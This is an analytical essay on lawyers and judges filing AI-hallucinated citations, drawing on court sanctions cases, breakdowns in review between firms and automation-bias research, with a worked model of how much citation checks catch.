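*Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, by the blogger Brinsa, describes a Los Angeles lawsuit against the insurer State Farm by a homeowner whose house was damaged by fire. On August 7, 2026, the homeowner's lawyers told the court that they could not find some of the cases cited in State Farm's filings. Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's outside lawyers, went back over the documents and reported that seven citations across eight filings were to cases that did not exist, and that others had wrong names or false quotations.

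Robinson had used Irys, an AI platform for legal work. She said she had believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally, but neither was true.

Irys's current documentation, as Brinsa describes it, lists a separate cite-check function that is supposed to confirm that a case exists, that the citation is accurate and that the decision is still good law. It is unclear which functions Robinson had or used. If the cite-check works as described, running it should have flagged the seven invented cases. But the description doesn't mention checking whether quotations are accurate or whether a case supports the argument, so the false quotations might have passed even if she had run it.

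This account comes from a single blog, and Robinson's belief about the software is her own explanation, though a believable one. Legal products combine drafting, search and citation checking in one window, and a polished citation looks the same whichever function produced it. Telling a lawyer to check citations accomplishes little if she believes the software has already checked them. A firm would have to tell her exactly what the product checks and what it checks against.

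### Text that changes after the check

A check covers only the version the checker saw. The Dove Cay lawyers looked up their cases early and never checked the quotations in the many revisions that followed. Revision can also introduce new errors, especially when a model does the revising.

The law firm Buchalter, in its *Response to Order to Show Cause by Plaintiff and Plaintiff's Counsel* (2025), apologized to a federal court for a lawyer who had used Microsoft Copilot "for editing purposes" on a reply about legal fees. He had not understood that Copilot could hallucinate and had not fully reviewed the final version before filing it.

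A model asked to tighten a paragraph rewrites it, and can change a quotation or citation in the process. Rollo also used AI partly to condense text that he already had. Editing seems safer than research because the lawyer isn't asking for any cases, so the lawyer may see no reason to repeat a cite-check afterwards. A second reader who compares the new paragraph with the old one for style may miss a changed page number.

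### Corrections that kept the error

In three of these cases, after an opponent or a judge exposed a false citation, the lawyers sent the court a correction that contained new errors or kept old ones. One would expect them to read the source before writing to the court again.

The day after the defendants exposed the false quotations in *Leiske*, Rollo filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the claims. For example, it still cited a Delaware decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil*, for the idea that people who manage an organization's affairs almost always have a personal financial stake aligned with it. *Perconti* is about the use of corporate money for personal benefit, and Will found that it contains no such idea.

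Removing the quotation marks made the error harder to find. Without them, the words read as the lawyer's own summary of the case, so a text search cannot reveal the error and someone has to read the decision. Lawyer A made the same change at Pinsent Masons.

When the defendants pointed out the remaining problems, Rollo replied that the authorities were real and supported his arguments. He also complained that the defendants should have consulted him before telling the court. Will rejected this because there is nothing to negotiate when a lawyer has submitted false citations.

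In *Lnu*, Sethi told the court that the two invented cases were typographical errors and offered real ones with similar names, replacing "Eduardo v. Garland" with *Udo v. Garland* and "Lay v. Holder" with *Lai v. Holder*. The replacements did not support his argument. Sethi had cited "Eduardo" twice to show that reports on conditions in a country can back up an asylum seeker's fears, but *Udo* mentions such reports only once, to distinguish an earlier case. *Lai* does not discuss affidavits, so Sethi asked to change "affidavits" in his brief to "corroboration", but overlooked a second place where the brief made the same claim. His correction did not address the two false quotations.

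The Ninth Circuit inferred that the lawyers had picked the real cases with the closest names to hide where the invented ones came from. At the hearing, Rounds denied three times that anyone had used AI, and minutes later conceded that it was possible. Sethi's brief for another client also cited "Eduardo." He replaced it with *Udo* there too, calling the original citation an error without telling the court that the case did not exist.

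Before Pinsent Masons sent its second letter, the AI program had read the full rule and correctly recommended that the firm admit the error and withdraw the claim. Lawyer A asked for a draft that explained why the firm had cited Rule 12.37(5) and did not apologize.

Poulton asked where the wording had come from. Lawyer A agreed that it was a summary, so Poulton replied that the letter should explain how the summary followed from "X Y and Z". Lawyer A pasted her message into the program, which replaced the placeholders with provisions. Poulton checked that the letter described those provisions accurately. She did not understand why Rule 12.37(5) was among them, but she approved the letter without showing it to Cottee. The letter told the court that the invented rule had been a summary of several real ones. Mullen found that explanation impossible to accept.

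In each of these corrections, the lawyers looked for a way to keep the sentence they had already filed. A proper correction starts from the source, even if the lawyer then has to withdraw the argument. Sullivan & Cromwell came closer to this when it reread every filing in the case and disclosed errors that nobody had complained about. It also told the judge about the AI use within two days of Dietderich learning of the problem.

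### Why courts spared some firms

Delaware's Rule 11, like the federal rule Castel applied in *Mata*, makes a firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Will ordered Richards, Layton & Finger to show what exceptional circumstances, if any, applied to it.

In November 2026, the judge fined Rollo $2,500, which he had to pay himself, and did not sanction the firm. According to Legal 500, she drew on the professional conduct rule for supervisors, which requires a firm to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers comply. The firm had banned unapproved AI tools in March 2023 and set up a working group in 2024. In July 2025, it adopted a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output. More than 200 employees had completed its ethics training by January 2026. The court concluded that the firm "did the right thing" and should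 not suffer because one lawyer bypassed its controls.

There is a good argument for this result. A firm cannot watch every partner edit every brief, and Rollo knew the policy better than almost anyone. Firms also have less reason to train their lawyers if the penalty under Rule 11 is the same whether or not they do.

The argument against excusing the firm starts from the wording of the rule, which makes joint responsibility the default and allows only exceptional cases to escape it. A written AI policy is no longer exceptional among large firms, so if a policy and a training course are enough, most of them will avoid joint responsibility. The policy also relied on review by an experienced lawyer, and Rollo was one. The firm had chosen him to lead its work on AI, and he had the unapproved tool because he was testing it.

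The policy did earn the firm credit for effort, which is the standard under the supervision rule, but that credit doesn't show that such policies prevent errors. Sullivan & Cromwell had a policy at least as demanding, with compulsory training that it tracked, and false citations still reached the court. Pinsent Masons' policy warned that AI output can be entirely fabricated and required a qualified person to check client work. The firms have not published how many errors their policies stopped, so it isn't possible to tell whether any of them work.

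Other judges gave policies less weight. In *Lnu*, Sethi and Rounds pointed to their firm's ban on AI to explain why they had blamed typing errors, though they had not given the court a written copy of the ban. The Ninth Circuit called the ban irrelevant because it did not make that explanation plausible or Rounds's denials at the hearing honest. Their other violations did not depend on whether anyone had used AI. The court fined each of them $2,500 and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It did not fine the firm, but for two years every lawyer there, including those who had nothing to do with the case, must state under penalty of perjury whether AI was used in a filing and certify that the citations and quotations refer to existing authority.

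Mullen quoted Pinsent Masons' policy as evidence against its lawyers, to show what they should have known. He publicly admonished Poulton, Cottee and the firm, and left further discipline to the solicitors' regulator, to which the firm had already reported itself. The firm also agreed to pay the extra costs its former clients had incurred.

Candor seems to matter more than policy in how courts treat individual lawyers. The Ninth Circuit wrote that lesser sanctions might have been enough if Sethi and Rounds had disclosed the use of AI in their first correction. Mullen thought an honest explanation and an apology in the second letter might have ended the matter. Castel had said something similar in *Mata*. In *Leiske*, the court weighed Rollo's initial attempt to shift the blame against his later acceptance of full responsibility.

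Penalties still vary a lot. Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026) describes *Fletcher v. Experian*, in which the federal appeals court for Texas and nearby states imposed another $2,500 sanction, on a lawyer who had not been open about using AI. In *Hill v. Foundation Media*, decided in September 2026, Judge Arun Subramanian declined to sanction anyone and hoped that the lawyer mainly responsible would not be punished. He suggested that firms consider having people write first drafts, so that young lawyers learn the skills they need. By contrast, in *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), which Will cited in her July order, a federal court in Alabama called a lawyer's conduct "recklessness in the extreme" and disqualified him over unverified AI citations.

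### Where each error passed

Outsiders found the errors in the *Prince Global*, *Leiske*, State Farm and Pinsent Masons filings. Rounds found two of the errors in *Lnu* himself, but only after the brief reached the court. The table lists the gaps that let errors through and what the lawyers relied on instead of the source.

| Gap | Where it occurred | What the lawyers relied on |
|---|---|---|
| Rule skipped | Sullivan & Cromwell | Training and a written duty to verify AI output |
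| Check done, errors missed | Sullivan & Cromwell; *Leiske* | A citation review or cite-check by other people |
| No licensed lawyer checked | *Lnu* | The unlicensed authors' checks of their own work |
| Approval without opening the source | Pinsent Masons | A colleague's research and another colleague's approval |
| Text changed after the check, or final version not fully reviewed | Dove Cay; Buchalter | An early lookup; an AI edit that seemed harmless |
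| Tool mistaken for a checker | State Farm's lawyers | A Westlaw connection and citation check that the tool did not provide |
| Correction not rechecked | *Leiske*; *Lnu*; Pinsent Masons | The sentence they had already filed |

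## What happens when a draft passes between firms and courts

At Pinsent Masons, Poulton barely read the letter because Cottee had already approved it. People in different organizations also rely on each other this way, though they know less about how the others work. A brief may go from one law firm to another, then to a local lawyer who files it, then to the opposing side and the judge. The hand-off problem arises when each recipient takes the previous holder's name as evidence that somebody checked the text.

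A recipient who accepts a draft without checking its citations assumes that the sender checked them and would have mentioned anything risky about how they produced the draft, and that nobody has changed the text since the check. These are reasonable things to believe about a competent colleague, but the sender may be counting on the recipient to do the checking.

Suppose three lawyers would each independently catch 80% of the false citations in a filing if they checked it. If all three check, fewer than 1 in 100 false citations get through. If two rely on the third, 1 in 5 get through, and if each relies on the others, nobody checks and every false citation gets through.

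### An outline sent to co-counsel

All of these assumptions failed within a week in *Lacey v. State Farm*, in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California (2025). Jackie Lacey was suing the insurer State Farm over coverage, and two firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, jointly represented her. The court had appointed a special master, the retired magistrate judge Michael Wilner, to settle a dispute over which documents State Farm could keep confidential. He asked both sides for a short brief.

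Trent Copeland, a partner at Ellis George, was preparing for a trial. On April 9, 2025, he emailed the K&L Gates lawyers notes and an outline of the arguments. He had done the research with Google Gemini, CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI tool, but he did not tell them and they did not ask.

According to Copeland's sworn statement, the drafting team found most of the brief's cases themselves but kept some of his. Nobody at either firm checked those citations before filing the brief on April 14. The drafters were relying on his research, and Copeland said he had assumed that somebody had done a cite-check. The team was also working from several drafts at once, so even a careful check of one might not have covered the version they filed.

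Wilner received the brief at about noon and started looking up its cases on Westlaw. A long quotation attributed to *National Steel Products*, a real California decision, was not in the opinion. He searched for *Booth v. Allstate* by citation and by name and concluded that it did not exist. At about 4pm, he emailed the lawyers about both problems.

Two hours later, the lawyers filed a new version without those two errors but with about half a dozen others. An associate wrote in an email that the team had included the two citations "inadvertently". The new version cited an Arizona decision for a sentence about California courts. It also replaced the invented quotation with real words from *National Steel Products*, but kept the old page number, 489. Wilner found the words on page 483 and ordered the lawyers to recheck every citation personally. Copeland's sworn list of corrections then gave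 the page as 477.

Wilner counted about nine wrong citations out of 27 in a ten-page brief, including at least two to cases that do not exist. He found that the lawyers' collective conduct was "tantamount to bad faith". He criticized Copeland for hiding where the research came from and the K&L Gates lawyers for not checking it. He thought the second filing was perhaps the worst, because by then the lawyers knew something was wrong with their research.

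Wilner threw out Lacey's briefs on the issue and refused her request for the documents. He ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, including about $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs. He did not penalize any individual lawyer, because he accepted the lawyers' apologies and considered the failure collective.

Wilner came close to including the false citations in an order. He wrote that he had been "persuaded (or at least intrigued)" by them and had looked them up to learn more. He also noted that the invented material was fairly accurate about the law, which may be why it didn't strike him as odd. Lacey's lawyers cited that accuracy in their defence, and he called it a weak excuse.

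### Local counsel who sign at the end

A lawyer who is not admitted to a court can ask to appear there for a single case, which is called appearing *pro hac vice*. Many courts allow this only if a local lawyer joins the case and takes responsibility for it. The visiting lawyer usually writes the briefs, and the local lawyer signs them.

Both sides used this arrangement in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi. The lead lawyers, Kathleen Wilson for Withers and Kathryn Williams for the city, came from Louisiana and Texas. Wilson drafted a brief with an AI program called First Drafts. Williams did research with software that, she first told the judge, was built for the places where her firm usually practiced, which did not include Mississippi. Neither checked the results, and three of their filings cited a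 total of six nonexistent cases.

Shauncey Ridgeway, the local lawyer for Withers, discussed the substance of the drafts with Wilson but did not check the citations. Mark McClinton, the city's local lawyer, had not seen the filings that carried his signature. He had let Williams sign earlier documents for him without reading them, and she kept signing for him. Neither local lawyer knew that anyone had used AI.

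After Judge Sharion Aycock ordered the lawyers to explain themselves, Ridgeway arranged a review of every citation her side had filed in that court, a check she could have arranged before signing. The review found a fake quotation and other misstatements of law in additional documents.

In June 2026, Aycock found that Ridgeway and McClinton had been careless but had not acted in bad faith. She removed both from the case, fined them $1,000 each and referred them to the bar authorities. She fined Wilson $2,500 and Williams $3,500 and barred them from appearing in her court for two years. McClinton, who read nothing, paid the same fine as Ridgeway, who at least discussed the drafts. Both had made the same promise to the court by signing, and neither had checked whether the cases existed.

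A federal magistrate judge in Delaware was more lenient towards local counsel in November 2026. Keckley (2026) reports in *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* that the judge found three lawyers had broken professional conduct rules over AI-invented authorities in a brief, but issued $3,000 sanctions against only two of them. The third, the local lawyer, said he had received the filing at the last minute, but he took responsibility for its errors.

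The Delaware court's rules, quoted in the blog post *pro hac*, normally require local counsel to file all papers, so the local lawyer is the last person who can stop a bad filing. There is a fair argument for sparing a local lawyer who had no time to check the brief.

But a local lawyer's signature also means least when the draft arrives at the last minute. If courts excuse local counsel because a draft came late, lead lawyers have little reason to send drafts earlier. A local lawyer can refuse to sign or ask the court for more time, and one who risks a fine will probably insist on seeing drafts sooner. Local counsel would then be more expensive, since clients would be paying them to check the filing as well as sign it.

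Having more lawyers sign a filing does not ensure that any of them has checked it. National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* describes a Kansas patent case in which five lawyers signed two filings containing errors from ChatGPT, and all five admitted that they had verified nothing. The lawyer who had used ChatGPT meant to check the citations but never did. His partners did not read the main filing. An associate read it and made a few changes but had not been assigned to check citations. Local counsel looked it over briefly and relied on the visiting lawyer.

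### Draft rulings in judges' chambers

Judges also sign text that other people draft, usually law clerks (recent graduates who work for a judge) and sometimes student interns. In October 2025, two federal judges, Neals (2025) in New Jersey and Wingate (2025) in Mississippi, explained in letters how they had issued flawed rulings that summer. They were responding to questions from Senator Charles Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee.

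An intern in Neals's chambers used ChatGPT for research on *In re CorMedix*, a securities case. The intern's law school had banned this, and so had Neals, but only orally. In Wingate's chambers, a clerk used the AI program Perplexity to help draft a temporary restraining order in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*. Both judges said every draft normally goes through several rounds of review, including a software citation check whose results the clerks verify. In both cases, an early draft went onto the public record before that review.

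The lawyers and the public had good reason to think that the judge had reviewed the published version of a ruling, but in this case the judge had not. The judges said the errors were published because the review was missed. That is plausible, but there is no way to know whether the review would have caught them.

Neals replaced his oral ban with a written one and said he had strengthened his review process, but he gave no details. A written ban is easier to enforce, but the intern had already ignored two bans. A ban also doesn't stop someone from releasing the wrong draft.

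Wingate's changes are more specific. A second clerk must now independently review every draft before it reaches him, and his staff print all the cited cases from Westlaw and attach them to the final draft. Staff cannot print a case that does not exist, so this step exposes invented citations, but someone still has to read the cases to check that they support the draft. The printouts also make it easy to recognize an unfinished draft, because it won't have them attached.

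On July 31, after both rulings came out, the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent judges and their staff interim guidance on AI. The office recommends that they independently verify everything an AI program produces.

Lawyers' errors can also end up in a ruling, because trial judges often ask the winning side to write a proposed order. A judge who signs one without checking it relies on its author much as local counsel relies on a visiting lawyer. *Payne v. State*, a Georgia case from May 2026, involved both a prosecutor and the trial court's order.

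### Whether the other side catches the errors

Lawyers for the parties exposed the errors in both judges' rulings, and Boies Schiller Flexner likewise caught Sullivan & Cromwell's errors in *Prince Global*. These examples support the common argument that hand-offs are not a serious worry because each side in an American court has a motive to find the other's mistakes. If opponents reliably found them, a skipped cite-check would embarrass the lawyer responsible but rarely mislead a court.

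The record in the cases here is mixed:

| Case | Who found the errors | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| *Lacey* | The special master | The two firms owed $31,100, and Lacey lost her request for documents |
| *Withers* | The judge | Four lawyers owed $8,000 in fines, and both clients lost their lawyers and their trial date |
| Delaware order | The court | Two of three lawyers faced $3,000 sanctions |
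| *Dec v. Mullin* | The appeals court | A public reprimand, with no fine |
| *CorMedix* | Defense lawyers | The judge withdrew an opinion that had been public for about three weeks |
| *Jackson Federation* | The defendants | The judge replaced his order after three days |

Judges, or the special master, found the errors in all four of the lawyers' filings. These cases don't show how often opponents miss errors, because there may be no ruling when an opponent quietly points out a false citation and the other side withdraws it. They do show some conditions under which an opponent is unlikely to help.

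A false citation can get past opposing counsel when nobody disputes the point it supports. In *Dec v. Mullin*, which the Seventh Circuit decided on March 30, 2026, a Polish woman appealed over an immigration waiver. Her brief cited two non-existent cases and an invented quotation, all in the section on the standard of review. That section sets out how closely an appeals court examines the decision below, and lawyers often reuse old text for it. The government's lawyers did not report the errors, and they had little reason to study a passage they agreed with.

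Bott (2026), in *7th Circ. Scolds Ex-Judge For Citing Fake Cases In Brief*, identifies Dec's lawyer as a former chief federal immigration judge. The lawyer told the court that she had never used AI and had "presumably" copied the passage from another brief, which she could not find. The court found her denial plausible, partly because the errors were few and mostly supported an undisputed point.

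If she was right, she treated an old brief as though somebody had checked it, and that brief may still contain the same false citations. Her account also means that a lawyer can file AI errors without using AI. A firm that checks only the drafts its own lawyers wrote with AI would miss these errors.

The opponent may be just as careless. In *Withers*, the city's brief asking for judgment without a trial cited *Miller v. City of Greenville*, which does not exist. Wilson and Ridgeway filed a response that cited two other non-existent cases. Aycock found the fake cases when she tried to look them up, and none of the four lawyers knew about the ones in their own filings until she told them. She could not decide the city's request on briefs that cited fake cases, and she cancelled the trial set for March 23, 2026.

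Sometimes the procedure gives the opponent no chance to check a filing. In *Lacey*, both sides filed their briefs at the same time, so State Farm's lawyers could not respond before Wilner read Lacey's brief. The Pinsent Masons application had no opponent.

Even an opponent who checks the citations has to pay for the work first and may not get the money back. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, in which a defense lawyer repeatedly filed briefs with false citations. In one brief, 14 of the 60 cited cases did not exist. He had put that brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself.

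The judge ended the case against his client in February 2026. In October, sixteen months after the first bad brief, she awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs to the lawyer who had reported the false citations. In *Lacey*, State Farm recovered a much smaller share of its spending. Its lawyers reported nearly $25,000 for preparing their brief and attending the sanctions hearing, though they would have had to write a brief anyway, and Wilner awarded $5,000. In *Withers*, the fines went to the court, not to the clients who had lost their trial date.

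In *Dec*, the Seventh Circuit wrote that the government's failure to catch the errors in its opponent's brief "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree". Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel's Obligations When AI-Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) reads this as a call for both sides to be vigilant, but not as a formal duty to audit the other side's brief. That limit seems right, because a formal duty would make one client pay for work that the other client's lawyer had already promised to do, and it would give careless lawyers someone else to rely on.

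When neither side checks the citations, only the judge can still catch a false one. The Seventh Circuit pointed out that judges have to track down the citations, question the lawyers and work out how serious the problem is, which takes time from other cases. Judges may also miss the errors. Wilner found the ones in *Lacey* because he was interested enough to look up the cases. If he had trusted the brief, he might have ordered State Farm to hand over documents based on an invented decision.

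Other lawyers could then have cited his order. It would have been a real ruling, so it would have passed an existence check. Neals and Wingate both said they had removed their flawed rulings from public view partly so that nobody would cite them. Nobody knows how many false citations have entered rulings unnoticed. As of October 2025, the Administrative Office was not systematically tracking even the cases where judges had taken action over AI in court filings.

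## Why reviewers miss errors in AI output

Some of the lawyers in these cases never opened a source, while others looked and missed the errors. Psychologists studied the second failure decades before language models existed, mostly with simulated cockpits and X-ray images. Their experiments explain some of what happened in the law firms, but much of it has a simpler explanation.

### Watching a machine that is usually right

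Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. A related problem is complacency, in which people stop watching a machine closely because it seems to be working. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) measured complacency in 40 people who used a simple flight simulator for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system monitored the gauges for malfunctions. They were supposed to catch any malfunction the system missed.

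*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), an earlier report from the same laboratory, describes the procedure with 24 participants. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. For half of the participants, the system caught the same number in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. The people with the alternating system were soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with the constant system caught far fewer. Whether the constant system caught 14 or 9 made no significant difference, so people seem to have relaxed because the system was predictable, even when it performed poorly.

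The experimenters had told everyone to concentrate on steering and fuel because the gauges were automated, so some of this neglect came from following instructions. But they had also told everyone to supervise the system and catch what it missed.

Complacency also depended on having other work to do. When Parasuraman and colleagues gave people only the gauges to watch, the participants caught the system's failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. A partner who reads a draft for its argument, style and strategy has several tasks, whereas a cite-checker with no other job is closer to the person who only watches gauges. This is a good reason to keep the cite-check separate from the general review.

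In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka tested whether people would have missed the same events without a machine. Eighty students did a similar flight task with 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid made mistakes and that their instruments never did.

The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Skitka calls the first mistake an omission error and the second a commission error. A lawyer makes an omission error by failing to notice that a case was overruled because the research tool gave no warning, and a commission error by filing a false quotation from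 the tool.

These students made errors even though they underestimated the aid. On average, they thought it was a little over 81% reliable, when it was 94% reliable. Telling lawyers that language models hallucinate is therefore probably not enough. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds.

Students who had the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those who worked alone. A drafting tool could likewise improve the average brief and still cause errors that its user would not have made alone.

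### Errors that hardly ever occur

People also miss more errors when errors are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), 12 people looked for a tool, such as a hammer, in images cluttered with overlapping photographs. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 30% when 1% did, and a share in between when 10% did. When tools were rare, people also decided much faster that an image had none, so they seem to have given up the search sooner.

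*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same problem in trained radiologists and airport security officers. The effect can be severe for the rarest items. In a baggage-screening game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

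Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) attributes many of the misses to hasty responses, and finds that most of the problem disappears when people can correct themselves. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), a study of 60 people, attributes the misses to drifting attention instead. The haste explanation is more hopeful for legal review, because a lawyer can always go back to an earlier page of a brief.

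Remedies have mostly failed, though. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven, including forcing people to respond more slowly. The only one that worked, mixing in bursts of images with frequent targets and telling people how they had done, also increased false alarms.

If the rare-error effect works the same way in brief review as in the tool experiment, a more accurate model still leads to fewer missed errors, but the improvement is smaller than the drop in the model's error rate. In the experiment, cutting the share of images with a target from 50% to 1% reduced the number of targets fiftyfold but the number of missed targets only about twelvefold, from 3.5 to 0.3 per 100 images.

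### A second pair of eyes

Skitka's team then compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. The team told some participants that they could verify the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000) reports that the pairs were as likely as the individuals to miss events the aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Neither the duty to verify nor the on-screen reminder had a significant effect. At Pinsent Masons, Lawyer A ignored much more detailed reminders from the AI program.

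Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, but the pairs missed far more than that. The experiment's design may be part of the reason, since the second student had to solve multiplication problems while watching the screen, and only the first could press the buttons. The result is therefore better evidence about a distracted colleague than about a second cite-checker who opens every case.

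Teaching students about the two kinds of error led them to follow fewer wrong instructions, but it didn't reduce omission errors. Skitka reports that students with this training followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with the standard training. A well-known 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that training cannot prevent automation bias, which seems too strong given this result. Still, the students taught about both kinds of error followed more than two in five of the wrong instructions.

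Wolfe's group also had two people search together as one of its seven remedies, and this did not help them find rare targets.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish trust, then made 12 of the remaining 40 wrong.

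| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings, normally | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists resisted the wrong advice best, but they still correctly rated fewer than half of the mammograms that came with it. The advice didn't come from an actual AI product, and a real one with that many errors would probably lose its users' trust. Even so, a lawyer reading a brief has to go and find the cited case, whereas these doctors already had the mammogram in front of them.

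*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites evidence that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also describes a simulation in which 223 healthcare professionals were less accurate with wrong AI advice than without AI advice. If lawyers behave similarly, they will be most inclined to trust a model on whether a case supports the argument, because that takes the longest to check.

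Some newer studies use language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes a randomized trial in which physicians who used a language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses when the model was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested 20 radiology residents on written breast-imaging cases, and those with more training had much lower odds of automation bias. The size of that difference is uncertain because there were so few residents.

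A trial in ordinary practice gives some reason to doubt that doctors simply copy what an AI gives them. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes on patients who had used a chatbot before the consultation with notes on patients who had not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial can't show whether the doctors would have caught any.

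### How a brief differs from a gauge

Experiments in which lawyers check a brief with planted false citations are hard to find, so applying the older results to law depends on how similar the tasks are. Some differences favor the lawyer. Students in the flight simulator had ten seconds to notice a malfunction before the gauge returned to normal, but a lawyer can reread a brief and check one citation at a time. Lawyers also risk fines and suspension, while the students were earning course credit.

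Checking is also harder for the lawyer, who has to open the source, whereas the students only had to glance at another part of the screen to see that the aid was wrong.

The rare-error effect applies most clearly to a partner who skims 40 citations for anything that looks wrong and stops when nothing does. It applies less to a checker who opens every source, because that checker has to make all 40 comparisons before finishing. Boredom can still make the comparisons careless, especially after 30 correct citations in a row.

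The finding about competing tasks probably applies best to professional review. Senior lawyers reviewing a brief and programmers who receive more AI-written code than they can read almost always check for several things at once.

### Forty citations and two checkers

Suppose a brief has 40 citations and each has a 6.57% chance of being false. That was one late-2025 model's measured error rate, and it serves here only as an illustration. The brief would contain between two and three false citations on average. If p is the chance that any one citation is false, the chance that the brief contains at least one is:

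> 1 − (1 − p)⁴⁰

A checker who catches 90% of false citations reduces p to a tenth of its value. A second checker helps less if the two tend to miss the same errors.

| Who checks | Chance that a given citation is still false | Chance of at least one false citation in the brief |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 6.57% | 93% |
| One person who catches 90% | 0.66% | 23% |
| A second, independent person who also catches 90% | 0.07% | 3% |
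| A second person who misses half of what the first missed | 0.33% | 12% |

The table assumes that each citation is false independently of the others, but a model that invents one case on an obscure question may well invent several. For the same average error rate, this clustering would leave more briefs with no errors and others with many.

It also assumes that the first checker is equally good at catching every kind of error, which isn't true of someone who checks only whether the cited sources exist. So the 90% could be right for one brief and far too high for another.

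The 3% figure holds only if the two checkers' misses are also independent. Experiments that show people the same image twice provide some evidence on this. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) found that most misses in simple searches were random, so a second look has a good chance of succeeding. But in some of the displays in *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people missed the same target both times in 12.8% of cases, almost double the 6.8% expected by chance.

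Those experiments tested one person looking twice, and two lawyers may differ more in which errors they miss. But if both lawyers only confirm that each case exists, both will miss any false quotation from a real case. A second checker helps most by using a different method, such as reading the cited passages after the first has confirmed that the cases exist. The 3% is close to a best case for two checkers of this quality.

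The table also assumes that every checker checks every brief. If the lone checker skips one brief in five, the chance that a brief goes out with a false citation rises from 23% to 37%, and the skipped briefs account for half of that 37%. Raising the checker's catch rate from 90% to 99% would still leave a 21% risk, nearly all of it from the skipped briefs.

### Lawyers who never looked

Most of the sanctioned lawyers in this record did not check the citations at all. LoDuca read none of the cases cited in *Mata*, neither firm checked Copeland's citations in *Lacey*, and none of the four lawyers in *Withers* verified theirs. On this view, they missed the errors through negligence, often made worse by a deadline, and no experiment on attention is needed to explain it.

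Many less prominent cases fit the same explanation. Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026) describes a lawyer in Maine who filed AI-generated citations without checking them. The judge ordered her to take a course and create clear procedures at her firm. The New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage* discusses *Cassata*, a New York malpractice case in which a junior lawyer apparently used AI for research and did not take the time to confirm the results.

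Some lawyers kept filing unchecked citations after plenty of warning. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) describes *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over an Oregon winery, in which three of the plaintiffs' briefs, filed over five months, contained 15 fake cases and eight invented quotations. When the errors came to light, the lawyers gave no explanation and offered to file a correction only if the defendants pursued sanctions. National Law Review reports that in *Flycatcher*, Judge Katherine Polk Failla wrote that the lawyer had failed to "learn from his mistakes". Inattention can't explain why a lawyer keeps filing unchecked citations after a judge has complained about them, though it might explain one bad brief.

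Courts also hold supervisors responsible. In *Hill v. Workday* (2026), the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that lawyers cannot meet their duty of candor without reading and understanding the authorities they rely on. The judge fined a supervising lawyer $1,001 over a subordinate's work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision*. He wrote that supervisors can fail in their duty even if they neither draft nor sign the filing.

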